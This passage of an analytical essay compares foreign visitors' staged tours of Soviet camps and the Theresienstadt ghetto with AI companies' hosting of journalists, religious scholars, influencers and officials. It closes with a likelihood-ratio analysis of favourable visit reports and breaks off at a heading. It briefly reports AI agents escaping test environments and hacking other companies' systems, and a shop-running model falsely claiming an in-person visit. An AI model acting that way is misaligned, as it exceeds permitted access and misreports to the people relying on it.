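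Jerzy Gliksman, a Polish socialist, toured the Bolshevo commune as a foreign visitor before the war and later saw the system behind it as a prisoner. Howe (1948), in *Slave Laborer's Story*, describes him as a leading member of the Bund, the Jewish socialist party, who stayed in Warsaw in 1939 until the German army had almost reached it. The Soviet authorities held him for a year in a forced-labour camp and killed his brother, the socialist leader Viktor Alter.

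Before his release in 1941, Gliksman asked a fellow prisoner what he could do for her, and she asked him only to tell the West. Time's *Books* column quotes another prisoner, an elderly scholar named Strovsky, as telling him, "They won't want to believe you anyway." Gliksman published his account in a New York Yiddish newspaper in 1946 and 1947 under the pen name Dr. Feliks, and then as a book, *Tell the West*, in 1948. According to Yleksikon's *Jerzy Gliksman* (2015), he also gave evidence in a Paris court case about Soviet forced labour.

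Gliksman's case is useful because he was the same man in both places. He learned the truth because he saw an ordinary camp from the inside. He did not need to become cleverer or more suspicious, and his politics had not blinded him to the truth.

### Wallace at Magadan in 1944

In May 1944 Henry Wallace, the vice-president of the United States, spent three days in Magadan and the goldfields of Kolyma, in the Soviet Far East. His host was Ivan Nikishov, who ran Dalstroi, the gold-mining enterprise of the NKVD, the secret police. At the start of June, Dalstroi had 73,672 prisoners and 94,014 free employees, though many of these employees were former prisoners whom it would not allow to leave.

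In the Wilson Center's *Three Days in "Auschwitz without Gas Chambers"*, the historian Vadim Birstein compares Wallace's book about the journey with prisoners' memoirs and Nikishov's secret telegrams. According to Thomas Sgovio, an American prisoner in Kolyma, the authorities took down the watchtowers around the Magadan camps and kept the inmates inside for three days, with films to watch. They filled the shops with goods from the warehouses. At the goldfields, members of the Communist youth league posed as miners, in new boots and with wristwatches borrowed from senior officials. At a model farm, good-looking office workers replaced the prisoners who tended the pigs. When Wallace confused them with a harmless question about the animals, the interpreter stepped in to help.

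Wallace accepted two embroidered landscapes as a present, believing that Nikishov's wife had made them. She was the commandant of the Magadan camp, where women prisoners did that kind of needlework.

Wallace did ask questions. He noticed that the miners were wearing American rubber boots, although the United States would not supply equipment for gold mining, and asked why. Nikishov told him they had been bought for cash early in the war. Wallace also asked several times how many people worked for Dalstroi and how much gold they produced. In *Telegram No. 16022* (1944), a report to the head of the NKVD, Nikishov wrote that he thought the guests had wanted to see a prison camp and were disappointed not to have seen "even a single prisoner".

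Wallace praised Dalstroi in a book in 1946. In 1952, after reading the memoirs of Elinor Lipper, a former Kolyma prisoner, he admitted in *Where I Was Wrong* that he had been "altogether too much impressed by the show". He also wrote that he had had no idea Magadan was a centre of forced labour. That claim is hard to reconcile with Nikishov's telegram, unless Nikishov had misread his guests or only some of them had suspicions. Owen Lattimore, the China specialist who travelled with Wallace, never took back his praise of their host.

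### The Red Cross at Theresienstadt in 1944

A visit to a Nazi ghetto is also relevant because the visitor was an official delegate with a humanitarian mandate. The comparison covers only how the evidence was produced and does not equate the ghetto with a Soviet showcase site, let alone with an AI company.

Theresienstadt was a ghetto for deported Jews in German-occupied Bohemia. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began asking for access in 1942 and waited twenty-two months, as its historian Palmieri relates in *What did he really see?* (2026). The German authorities postponed the visit five times. Meanwhile, according to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*, the SS had prisoners plant rose bushes in the square, put up a bandstand and fit out a school where nobody ever taught a lesson. In May 1944 the SS deported 7,500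 people to Auschwitz to make the ghetto look less crowded. Officials checked the visitors' whole route several times before they arrived on 23 June.

The ICRC sent Maurice Rossel, a doctor who had worked for it since February. Nazi officials stayed with him throughout, and the only adult inmate he could talk to was Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish administration, who had to give the visitors falsified statistics. Two Danish delegates could also speak to the Danish prisoners. But according to Fracapane's *The visit of the international delegation*, the camp authorities had gathered these prisoners on the eve of the visit, told them how to behave, and threatened to deport anyone who revealed the real conditions.

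Rossel wrote a favourable report, which described Theresienstadt as a "final camp" from which people were not normally sent elsewhere. The SS deported more than 18,000 of its inmates to Auschwitz that autumn. The Danes also missed the deception, though they wrote with more sympathy and restraint.

Palmieri thinks Rossel knew he was watching a show. Rossel repeatedly expressed astonishment in the report, remarked that the ghetto had food that people could not find in Prague, and devoted five of his 38 photographs to a fire drill. Palmieri may be right, but the phrase "final camp" is plainly false, with no visible irony. Oorlogsbronnen's *Maurice Rossel* records that Rossel stood by what he had written when the film-maker Claude Lanzmann interviewed him in 1979. If he was hinting at the truth in 1944, the hints were too faint to help the people in the ghetto.

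### Which explanations fit the cases?

Freedom to leave the route is the best-fitting explanation. Jones and Gide could look at things that nobody had arranged, while Wallace and Rossel could not. Wallace once climbed through a broken fence and started up a hill above Magadan, but his interpreter and an NKVD major called him back. But this freedom cannot explain Duranty, who knew roughly what was happening in the villages without going there and still denied the famine.

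Language helped Jones and Gide a great deal, but only because the people they met could talk to them without too much fear. Wallace had studied Russian for two years and chatted with some of the people posing as miners. The Danish delegates shared a first language with prisoners whom the authorities had threatened the night before. A visitor who speaks the language may still be talking to a frightened witness or an actor, and hosts know this. Before Wallace heard a prisoners' choir in Magadan, the authorities sent away two singers because they spoke English.

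Informants outside the host's control had a stronger effect, although it depended on whether the visitor was willing to listen. Serge told Gide by letter what to look for. Lipper's memoir corrected Wallace, but only after he had published his praise. The head of the ICRC's delegation in Germany suspected as early as 1942 that Theresienstadt was a concentration camp, but Rossel's report was still favourable. Herriot had French diplomats to warn him, yet he denied the famine in public.

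Knowing a subject did surprisingly little to help visitors see past the tour. Wallace, a former secretary of agriculture, visited every farm and experiment station he could. He wrote about pollinating bees and hothouse tomatoes at Kolyma, but didn't notice that prisoners grew the tomatoes. The Webbs knew a great deal about institutions and were also misled. Gide, who did see past the tour, admitted that he knew nothing about factories and watched the people instead. Perhaps experts look hardest at the things they understand, and a host who knows the guest's field can prepare those things first. Skill at inspection would have been more useful, but Rossel had some and was still misled at Theresienstadt. ICRC delegates normally insisted on private interviews with prisoners because camps had time to tidy up before a visit. The Germans refused to allow interviews at Theresienstadt, and the visit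 went ahead anyway.

Prior sympathy is the usual explanation for why visitors were taken in. In *Spectator Sport*, a review of Hollander's book, FitzLyon blames "prejudice compounded by ignorance" and names both Wallace and Lattimore. Clark, reviewing a history of the Soviet camps, describes Wallace as determined to think the best of a wartime ally. That sounds right for Wallace, but Gide arrived at least as committed and still saw past the tour. The difference may lie in what each man sympathised with. Gide loved an ideal of equality and could hold the Soviet government to it, so the hovels beside the hotel shocked him more than they would have shocked a conservative. Wallace wanted the alliance to work, and a prison camp would have been an embarrassment to it.

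Some visitors also needed their host to let them in again. Duranty lived and worked in Moscow, while Jones had no post there to protect. Otten titles a discussion of the Moscow press corps "Working Under a Sword of Damocles". The ICRC feared that if it refused the trip to Theresienstadt, or gave offence afterwards, it would lose its chance of reaching other camps. It kept Rossel's report private. The Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt* reproduces an American official's explanation from September 1944 that the organisation feared both serving German propaganda and angering the Germans. This dependence probably affects what visitors write more than what they notice.

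### Private doubt and public praise

The Soviet files suggest that visitors' published accounts often did not reflect what they believed. Readers in the 1930s had only those accounts and took them as sincere. Howell (2014), reviewing *Showcasing the Great Experiment*, describes David-Fox's finding that many celebrated guests "knew the rules of the game of Soviet friendship". They argued with their guides and complained in letters home, then praised Soviet achievements and anti-fascism in public. Feuchtwanger, who grumbled about his hotel and wrote a book defending the show trials, was an extreme example of this common behaviour.

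Wallace's party may have had a similar gap. John Hazard, who interpreted for Wallace, was an expert on Soviet law. Lattimore told a biographer in 1982 that Hazard had admitted seeing plenty of prison stockades near Magadan, and that the Russians had told him frankly what they were. This account is second-hand and was given 38 years after the visit. But Hazard's own 1987 memoir, though confusing, mentions barbed-wire enclosures at the goldfields. If he did see prison stockades in 1944, one member of the party knew the crucial fact, but the vice-president's book omitted it.

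Many guests kept quiet because they thought criticism would help Hitler, not simply out of cowardice. Even Gide hesitated. Serge wrote in his diary that he found Gide anxious and full of scruples about crossing a frontier. In his foreword, Gide admits that hostile parties will use his book, and says he would not have published it had he stopped believing in the cause. A more cautious visitor who had made the same observations might have written a book like *Soviet Communism*.

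A favourable account could therefore come from a visitor who was deceived or from one who had doubts and left them out, and readers can rarely tell which from the published text.

This evidence comes from a handful of people who are famous because they were spectacularly right or wrong. They are not a random sample of the tens of thousands of foreigners who made the trip, and scholars tend to study the well-known ones. The thesis *The Soviet pilgrimage*, for instance, covers four American writers out of the hundreds of writers, journalists and academics who went. Engineers and teachers who saw the truth and told only their families have mostly left no record. The possible causes also occurred together. Jones spoke the language, travelled freely and had no job in Moscow to lose, so his case cannot show which of these mattered most. The cases give good reason to suspect that certain conditions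 help mislead visitors, above all the host's control of the route and witnesses, but they cannot show how often a controlled tour misleads its guests.

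## What happens when AI companies host outsiders?

Historians have been able to check what visitors to the Soviet Union wrote against their hosts' files. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies has seen files of that kind, so readers have to rely on what guests publish and what reporters later find out. To judge these accounts, readers need to know who picked the guests, what the guests could see, what they had agreed to keep confidential, and why the event was held. Companies and their lobbyists arranged the events described here to get press coverage, ask for advice, promote a product or deal with governments. They did not invite guests to any of these events to check whether staff follow the company's safety procedures.

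### Reporters at the office

In 2019 Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI for a profile that *MIT Technology Review* published the following February. The profile described a lab that had grown secretive and competitive despite its founding promise of openness. Hao also interviewed nearly three dozen people and drew on internal documents, and without these sources she could hardly have tested the company's account of itself. OpenAI did not speak to her again for three years.

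When Lewis-Kraus first visited Anthropic in May 2025, eight of its ten floors were off limits, but he could inspect the office shop that Claude ran. It was a small fridge with an iPad, stocked at the time with Japanese cider and an ageing bag of potatoes. He learned the more interesting stories about the shop from other sources. Claude had insisted that it once visited its business partner's headquarters in person, at the Simpsons' address. An accidental sale of tungsten cubes had cut the shop's net worth by 17 per cent in a single day in April, a month before he arrived, so he must have learned about it from staff or records. It counts in Anthropic's favour that he could learn about such failures, but they involved only a vending machine, and a company may be much less open about failures that could hurt someone.

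*I went inside OpenAI's secretive San Francisco headquarters* (Smith, 2026) describes a looser visit. OpenAI had invited Smith, a technology journalist, to an off-the-record educational seminar. Staff told the guests not to photograph anything but left them fairly free to wander before it began. Smith found a player piano without a stool, and a booth with a giant papier-mâché frog and pamphlets about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The bathrooms had toothbrushes and eye drops, presumably for people who had worked all night.

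The article includes all of this but not the content of the seminar. Smith drew one larger conclusion from the long explanatory signs on the walls and the invitation itself, that OpenAI had begun trying to tell its own story before other people told it. That is a fair inference about publicity, but the article contains nothing about how the company tests its models, and Smith never suggests that it does.

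### Religious scholars at Anthropic

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models. In the autumn of 2025 he began approaching religious thinkers. According to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), the company has since met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Staff wanted to learn how good character forms, and hoped to use the answers to train Claude and revise its "constitution", the document describing the values they want it to have.

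The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) gives a second purpose, to raise the possibility that AI models are conscious. Nobody asked the scholars to certify that Claude was safe. Guests at a March 2026 meeting did discuss topics that bear on safety, including how Claude should respond to users at risk of self-harm and how it should regard its own possible shutdown, according to The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026). But advice on these questions is not evidence of how the model actually behaves.

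At that meeting, about 15 Christian leaders spent two days in discussion at the company's headquarters and had a private dinner with senior researchers. The invitations were fairly informal. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that one guest, Greg Cootsona, was contacted by email, and that another, Brian Patrick Green, was reached through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. A meeting in late April added Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants.

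Many of the guests had to sign nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company demanded that key aspects of many conversations stay confidential. One evening in April, after a day of sessions, an Anthropic leader treated a group to dinner at an expensive tasting-menu restaurant in San Francisco. Olah sat next to Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer whose dissertation was on the ethics of machine consciousness. Navon noticed that Olah and his colleagues were relating to Claude "like a conscious being". This was a real finding from the visit, because Navon would not have learned from company documents how the staff talked about Claude over dinner, and he had the training to see what it implied.

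Some guests published their own accounts. Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and a member of the Bahá'í community, describes two days at the company in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026). Nicholas writes that the room went quiet when a participant described telling Claude to take all the time it needed and receiving something close to gratitude in reply. The article covers loneliness, discernment and the value of rest warmly, but does not mention tests, monitoring or incidents. Nicholas also tells fellow investors that such conversations signal where the opportunity lies. D. Z. Kalman, whose reflections appear in the Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026), hoped that Silicon Valley would stop seeing religious wisdom as "niche and divisive".

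Reporters who interviewed the guests heard more mixed accounts. Some of the Christian leaders had wondered whether Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Trump administration, wanted political allies. All four who spoke to The Washington Post came to believe that the company sincerely wanted outside views, though one would speak only anonymously. The New York Times interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers. Many arrived doubting that AI models might have feelings or awareness, and many left ready to take the question seriously. At least a few became converts, while others remained uneasy. Some of them thought Anthropic was quite concerned with protecting Claude.

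Green rejected the charge of "ethics washing", or borrowing religion's moral seriousness to improve a company's reputation. He argued that religious thinkers would quickly notice if a company was insincere. The Soviet record weakens this argument, because the hosts at places like Bolshevo often believed in what they were showing, so guests could not have relied on detecting insincerity. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, wondered whether it made sense to ask if executives mean what they say, and suggested looking at what they do and what their business model rewards. Green said that participants in his meeting had asked what anyone was supposed to do with the discussion now that it was over.

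In a session Anthropic held with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants kept returning to how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before consequential actions. When the researchers built the tool into the model's decision loop, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal evaluations, although they did not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause. No other event described here led to a result as relevant to safety. The evidence that the tool works comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the scholars' impressions of the company do not affect it.

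### OpenAI's retreat for influencers

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI took a group of social media creators to Wildflower Farms, a resort in New York's Hudson Valley, for what it called "Summer Camp". The guests had beekeeping, painting and long farm-to-table dinners, along with classes on the company's products. *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead* (Sataua, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune the aim was to give them practice with its new ChatGPT Work tools. The guests did not visit a lab, so the retreat could not be evidence about safety practice, but it is still useful here because so much of the hosting took place in public.

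OpenAI would not say how many people it had invited to its influencer retreat or how many had declined, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*. Most of the known guests already promoted AI tools or gave career advice, and several had well over 100,000 followers. One guest, Grace McCarrick, told viewers that "the entire thing feels thoughtful", including the seating. The Next Web's *OpenAI flew influencers to a nature resort to fix its image* reports that rooms at the resort can cost more than $2,000 a night, and that OpenAI would not say whether it had paid the creators or expected them to post.

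Many furious viewers complained about data centres, energy and water, and called the guests sellouts. At least one guest deleted a post. Influencers had met a similar reaction after the clothing company Shein flew them to its factories in 2023. So an audience that can see the hospitality may discount the praise or even turn against the host. But this depends on the hospitality being visible. Anthropic reportedly held a quieter dinner for creators to promote Claude and drew no such anger.

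### Officials and legislators

Congressional aides often tour technology companies at someone else's expense, and they must publicly disclose these gifts of travel. Moore (2025), in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, used these disclosures to describe trips in August 2025 that included Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. The agendas usually did not include watchdog groups.

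A nonprofit called the Innovative Future Collective sponsored many of the later trips. It took senior aides to AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, where they stayed in a five-star hotel. Moore (2026), in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, found that 12 of the group's 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists, and that at least six had lobbied for AI interests such as OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group says its programme lets lawmakers "directly witness AI's capabilities". It probably does, and a demonstration of what a system can do might even alarm an aide, but it doesn't show how the company controls the system.

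In May 2026 another industry nonprofit, the ITI Institute, paid for a dozen aides to spend three days in Austin, where they went on tours, ate with their hosts and heard from executives of firms such as Dell, Google and Nvidia. The aides came from the committees and offices that would decide what happened to federal AI legislation. Sludge's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) points out that two members of the House unveiled a 269-page draft bill four days after the aides got home. The timing explains why the hosts wanted these aides, but a draft that long must have been nearly finished before the trip, so the trip can't have influenced much of its text.

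Governments have also sent officials to ask for access to a model rather than a tour. In late May 2026, senior European Commission officials went to San Francisco to press Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model the company had released to a restricted group the month before. They also wanted to know more about what Mythos could do, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. Anthropic's position was that it needed Washington's agreement before giving a foreign government access. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had already blocked some attempts to widen the release on national security grounds. With access, European experts could have tested the model, which a tour would not have allowed.

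Australia got further, signing a memorandum with Anthropic. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, met the company in the United States on 11 August 2025, according to a meeting brief released under freedom of information law (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2026). More meetings and negotiations followed. *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026) announced the resulting memorandum, under which Anthropic will share findings about the risks and capabilities of AI and take part in safety and security evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute. Shepparton News reports that when Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a talk in Canberra around the time of the signing, reporters could watch but news photographers had to stay outside. Anthropic would not comment on the ban.

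Almost all the value of these contacts as evidence comes from the evaluations they may lead to. An official who meets a company's leaders learns little about its systems and may end up repeating the company's own description. A second Australian brief, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), begins with cautious wording, stating that Anthropic "positions itself as a safety-focused AI developer". The same sentence then repeats, without attribution, the claim that the company invests heavily in research to make its models safe and reliable.

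Companies can choose who answers the questions even when legislators call the meeting. The European Parliament's internal market committee asked to hear from Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, but the company sent her colleague Greenberg instead. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that committee members were annoyed. They could complain in public, but they still had to question Greenberg.

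### The events side by side

The table leaves out the government negotiations, because the public knows little about what happened in the room.

| Event and purpose | Who chose the guests | Open and closed | Reporting terms | What people published | What the visit itself revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: magazine profile | OpenAI agreed to host one reporter | Three days at the office | Host expected a profile | A critical profile | The leaders' own case; interviews and documents supplied the means to test it |
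| Anthropic, 2025–26: magazine profile | Anthropic agreed to host one writer | Two of ten floors open; chaperone | Host expected a profile; a press officer attended at least one meeting | A long, often comic profile | Tight security, staff attitudes, the state of the shop |
| OpenAI, May 2026: educational seminar | OpenAI invited journalists | Free movement near the seminar room beforehand | Seminar off the record; no photographs | An article about the building | Décor, signs, pamphlets |
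| Anthropic, 2025–26: advice on morality; discussion of AI consciousness | Anthropic, partly through contacts | Long sessions with researchers; dinners | Many signed nondisclosure agreements on unpublished research | Guests' essays; news reports based on interviews | How staff talk about Claude; their apparent sincerity |
| OpenAI, August 2026: product promotion | OpenAI; it kept the number of refusals private | A resort, with no lab | OpenAI would not say whether guests had to post | Upbeat videos, then criticism | How the products work |
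| US congressional trips, 2025–26: briefing and lobbying | Industry-backed nonprofits | Company tours, dinners, executives | Aides had to disclose the travel | Filings and news reports | Sponsors and itineraries; little about what aides concluded |

Of these accounts, only Hao's profile seriously tested the host's claims about itself, and she could do that because she had so much material that the host had not given her. Lewis-Kraus and Smith, the reporters with the best view of daily life in the offices, learned mostly about atmosphere. The scholars probably had the deepest conversations, but they were there to discuss what Claude is and ought to be.

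### Why do companies restrict their guests?

Anthropic has good reason to fear theft, since a rival or a foreign intelligence service could gain a great deal from a copied model or an unguarded screen. Its precautions apply to employees as well as visitors. It allows almost no branded merchandise, a placard at the exit reminds staff to hide their badges, and few people inside the company can access the models themselves. A visitor can therefore infer little from the closed floors.

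Unpublished research is a reasonable ground for a nondisclosure agreement too, but only until the company publishes it. Shortly after the March meeting, members of the interpretability team published a paper suggesting that systems like Claude may have "functional emotions". After that, a guest who had heard about the work presumably had little left to keep secret. Anthropic's broader demand that the conversations stay confidential has no such time limit. Even so, 20 people talked to The New York Times, and they could describe the dinners, the arguments and their own changes of mind.

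Other restrictions are harder to justify on these grounds. Banning photographers from a talk that reporters may attend protects no secret, and an influencer's refusal to attend a retreat is not confidential technical or business information. An off-the-record seminar may let staff speak more frankly, but this benefits the people in the room, while readers have to take the guests' conclusions on trust. To learn how much of a company's secrecy is for security, a visitor could start by asking the reason for each rule.

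### Where the Soviet comparison holds

The labs most closely resemble VOKS in how they choose guests. Anthropic asked its contacts for names, much as Malraux sent other writers to VOKS, and a company that recruits this way will tend to meet people who get on with its friends, even if nobody plans it. OpenAI's choice of guests for its retreat resembles the Soviet preference for sympathisers. But OpenAI also invited Smith, who had once accused the company of lobotomising ChatGPT, and many of Anthropic's scholars arrived sceptical about machine feelings. VOKS also invited some sceptics, and was particularly proud of the ones it won over.

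The tasting menu and the resort cabin are familiar techniques of hospitality, but asking for advice may be more effective than either. Cootsona remembers Anthropic staff saying, "These questions have become too big for us." A scholar who hears this from people building some of the world's most powerful software is likely to feel useful and important, much as Marquet warmed to the company of Leningrad's artists. The remark can have that effect even if it is completely honest. Elizabeth Dias, who wrote the account in The New York Times, felt something similar after interviewing Olah in May, and only then realised that he had the expertise and zeal "of an effective evangelist".

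Researchers spent most of the March meeting explaining what they had found inside their models, so it would be unfair to attribute the scholars' change of mind to the dinner alone. A good argument should persuade an open-minded guest. But the company supplied the arguments, the data and the dinner, and nobody can say afterwards how much each contributed. The Webbs were in a similar position when they wrote about Soviet institutions from documents that their hosts had sent them.

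Guests also depend on the host for future access. OpenAI did not speak to Hao for three years. She kept reporting, but another journalist might well take the silence as a warning. Smith writes that it feels almost impossible to reach a person at the company, which makes an invitation more valuable and perhaps makes a guest less willing to offend the company. Anthropic told participants in March that it planned a series of gatherings, so a scholar who enjoyed the first had a reason to stay on good terms with it. Publishers can also have commercial ties to AI companies. The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, which it disclosed in its article about Anthropic's summit. Soviet guests who earned fees from Moscow newspapers rarely told their readers at home about the payments.

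### Where it breaks down

The important change since the Soviet tours is that reporters can now reach people inside the host organisation. A free press is often given as the main difference, but Western newspapers were already free in 1933, when they printed both Jones's reports of famine and Duranty's denial, which prevailed for years. Hao's sources could describe OpenAI from the inside and go home afterwards, whereas a guide reported on a Soviet writer who spoke frankly to Feuchtwanger. Employees of AI companies can lose jobs and money by speaking, and confidentiality agreements keep many of them quiet. But losing a job is far less terrible than being sent to a labour camp, and former employees can talk to a reporter who has never visited the office.

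Courts provide evidence that the host did not choose. When Smith visited, a lawsuit by Elon Musk was revealing new details every day about OpenAI's origins and leadership. An academic author commenting on the *New Yorker*'s extract from *What Is Claude?* objected to its praise of the staff's integrity and pointed to the $1.5 billion case over pirated books, which Anthropic had settled. But lawsuits uncover facts about the matter in dispute, and few are about whether a company ran its safety tests properly.

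Records of these visits also become public sooner. Historians had to wait until after 1991 for most of VOKS's files, while Australians could read a partly redacted brief about Charlton's meeting within about a year. Congressional travel filings appear even faster. But these disclosure laws apply only to guests who work for the state. They don't require the company to release its own notes about whom it invited, who declined, and what its press officers thought of the results. Those notes would be the nearest modern equivalent of the guides' reports.

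Elected politicians can also question the companies that host visits. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that 29 House Democrats wrote to both chief executives the following month to demand an explanation and called for hearings. The Soviet government denied the famine and faced no questions at home, where no legislator could have sent Stalin such a letter.

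The companies also talk about criticism differently. In the published text of his Vatican speech of 25 May 2026, Olah said that AI needed people outside the labs' incentives who would be "our earnest, thoughtful, critics" (Olah 2026). OpenAI has said that it values creators who ask tough questions. It is hard to imagine Arosev, the head of VOKS, inviting criticism in this way, though it is easy for a company to do so. How a company treats its critics afterwards is better evidence, and Hao's experience is not evidence in OpenAI's favour.

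The biggest difference may be that anyone can try the product. Readers who doubt an article about Claude can question Claude for an hour, whereas readers who doubted Shaw in 1931 had no way to check a Soviet village for themselves. Thousands of people test Claude this way, and they find faults that no host would show visitors. This advantage shrinks when a company reserves its most capable model for selected users, as with Mythos, which Commission officials had to travel overseas to request. Trying the public version also reveals little about how the company monitors it or what staff do when they find a problem.

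Safety failures at an AI lab are harder for a visitor to see than famine was in the Soviet Union. Jones found starving people when he got off his train, because anyone who reached an ordinary village could see the famine. Smith had some freedom to leave the seminar room and found a papier-mâché frog. Even a visitor who got past the guards at Anthropic and walked through all ten floors would mostly see people at screens, and could not tell whether one of them had skipped a safety test.

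## How much should a favourable visit report change our minds?

A favourable report from a controlled tour is usually only weak evidence that a company's safety practice is good, because the visitor might well have written the same report if the practice were bad. We can measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change our minds, and the further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the evidence should change them.

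### An invented example

This example uses invented figures, since nobody has measured how often visitors to AI labs get things right. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's safety practice is sound. A visitor then tours the lab and publishes a report. If the practice is sound, the report has a 95% chance of being favourable. If the practice is unsound, the chance is still 80%, because the host picked a route that misses most of the faults.

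If 100 sound companies and 100 unsound ones each host one visitor, and the sound companies get 95 favourable reports while the unsound ones get 80, then 95 of the 175 favourable reports, or 54%, are about sound companies. A reader who was 50% confident that a company was sound should therefore move by about four percentage points after a favourable report. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19, which turns even odds into odds of 1.19 to 1, the same 54%. With that ratio, a sceptic who began at 20% should move to about 23%, and an admirer who began at 90% should move to about 91%.

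An unfavourable report has a much larger effect. The sound companies get five of these and the unsound ones get 20, so belief that a company is sound falls from 50% to 20%. A favourable report has less effect because the host has made it very likely in advance. Readers can expect one seven times in eight, so their belief before the visit already takes most of its effect into account. The average of the beliefs a reader might end up with, weighted by probability, has to equal the reader's present belief. Otherwise the reader could predict the change of mind and ought to make it now. Seven rises of about 4.3 points therefore balance one fall of 30.

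The 80% figure matters most here. If the visitor could see enough to lower it to 30%, as an inspector who picks records at random might, the same favourable report would raise belief to 76%. A longer or warmer report from the same tour would not have that effect. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls evidence neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, and good news if it becomes more probable as the truth gets better. By that definition, the report in the example is only weakly good news.

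### Many visitors on one route

If five visitors investigate separately and all write favourable reports, their likelihood ratios of 1.19 multiply to about 2.36, and belief rises to 70%. An unsound company would receive five favourable reports only about a third of the time. If one of the five reports were unfavourable, belief would drop to 33% despite the other four. It takes about eight favourable reports to cancel an unfavourable one.

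A reader may multiply the ratios only if the reports are independent, meaning that, given the truth about the company, one visitor's verdict does not help predict another's. Reports from five guests who walk the same route and meet the same staff are not independent. If one guest missed a problem because of the route, the others probably missed it too. In the extreme case where the route alone settles the verdict, five favourable reports are as likely as one, so belief stays at 54%. Real groups fall between this extreme and full independence. The 15 or so Christian leaders who visited Anthropic in March 2026 probably noticed different things, but they spent the same two days with the same researchers, so their impressions count as far fewer than 15 independent reports.

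Many readers will miss the overlap between reports based on the same tour. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found experimentally that many people double-count information when several sources repeat it, so their beliefs swing too far. On a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median score was 0.68, against 0.05 in a control group whose sources did not overlap. Higher stakes barely lowered the median, to 0.65, but in a simpler version of the task it fell to zero. People can apparently correct for overlap when it is easy to see, but it seldom is in a magazine profile, which may not mention who else took the same tour.

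### Which guests, and which reports?

Favourable reports are weaker evidence when the host invites sympathetic guests. The table keeps the 50% starting point and uses invented figures for several kinds of selection.

| What the reader sees | Chance if practice is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise from an ordinary guest | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Praise from a friendly guest | 99% | 95% | 51% |
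| Criticism from a friendly guest | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| Criticism from a hostile guest | 60% | 75% | 44% |
| One favourable report, published because it was favourable, from five separate visits | Almost 100% | 99.97% | 50% |

A friendly guest would praise the company almost regardless of what the visit showed, so the praise should raise our confidence in its safety practice only slightly, though criticism from the same guest should lower it a lot. André Gide's criticism of the Soviet Union carried weight because he had been sympathetic to it before his visit. Similarly, an attack by someone who would probably have attacked the company anyway is weak evidence against it.

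In the bottom row, the reader sees a favourable report as long as any of the five visitors liked the place. Even an unsound company will almost always please at least one of them, so the report is practically worthless as evidence. The other four accounts may go unpublished without anyone suppressing them, because the visitors signed a confidentiality agreement or want to be invited back. If readers knew that five people had gone, they could treat the four missing reports as a warning, but hosts rarely publish the number, and OpenAI did not for its influencer retreat.

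Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how well people allow for this sort of selection in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. Their 414 subjects, students at Columbia and New York University, played a game in pairs. The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. In a red urn, 45% of the balls were As, compared with 10% in a yellow one. Senders could choose which balls to show but could not lie about them, and they earned more the more strongly the receiver believed the urn was red.

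When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers on average put the chance of a red urn at 82%, which is about right. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, they still put it at 64%. A yellow urn will produce at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time, so if every sender had shown the best ball, the right answer would have been very close to 50%.

A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", did not do that. They held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, so an A was rather stronger evidence than the theory predicts. Even after allowing for this, receivers in that version of the game were about 10 percentage points too optimistic. Some people at AI companies are presumably deception averse too, and would refuse to help with a misleading tour. Their tours deserve more trust, but a reader can't easily tell which tours are theirs.

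Receivers made mistakes of about the same size when senders withheld balls altogether. Selection did more harm overall because it was much more common. Senders with plenty of balls to choose from nearly always showed as many as the rules allowed. A busy two-day programme works in much the same way, because the guest sees something every hour and goes home without noticing that anything was left out.

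### Why don't hosts have to reveal everything?

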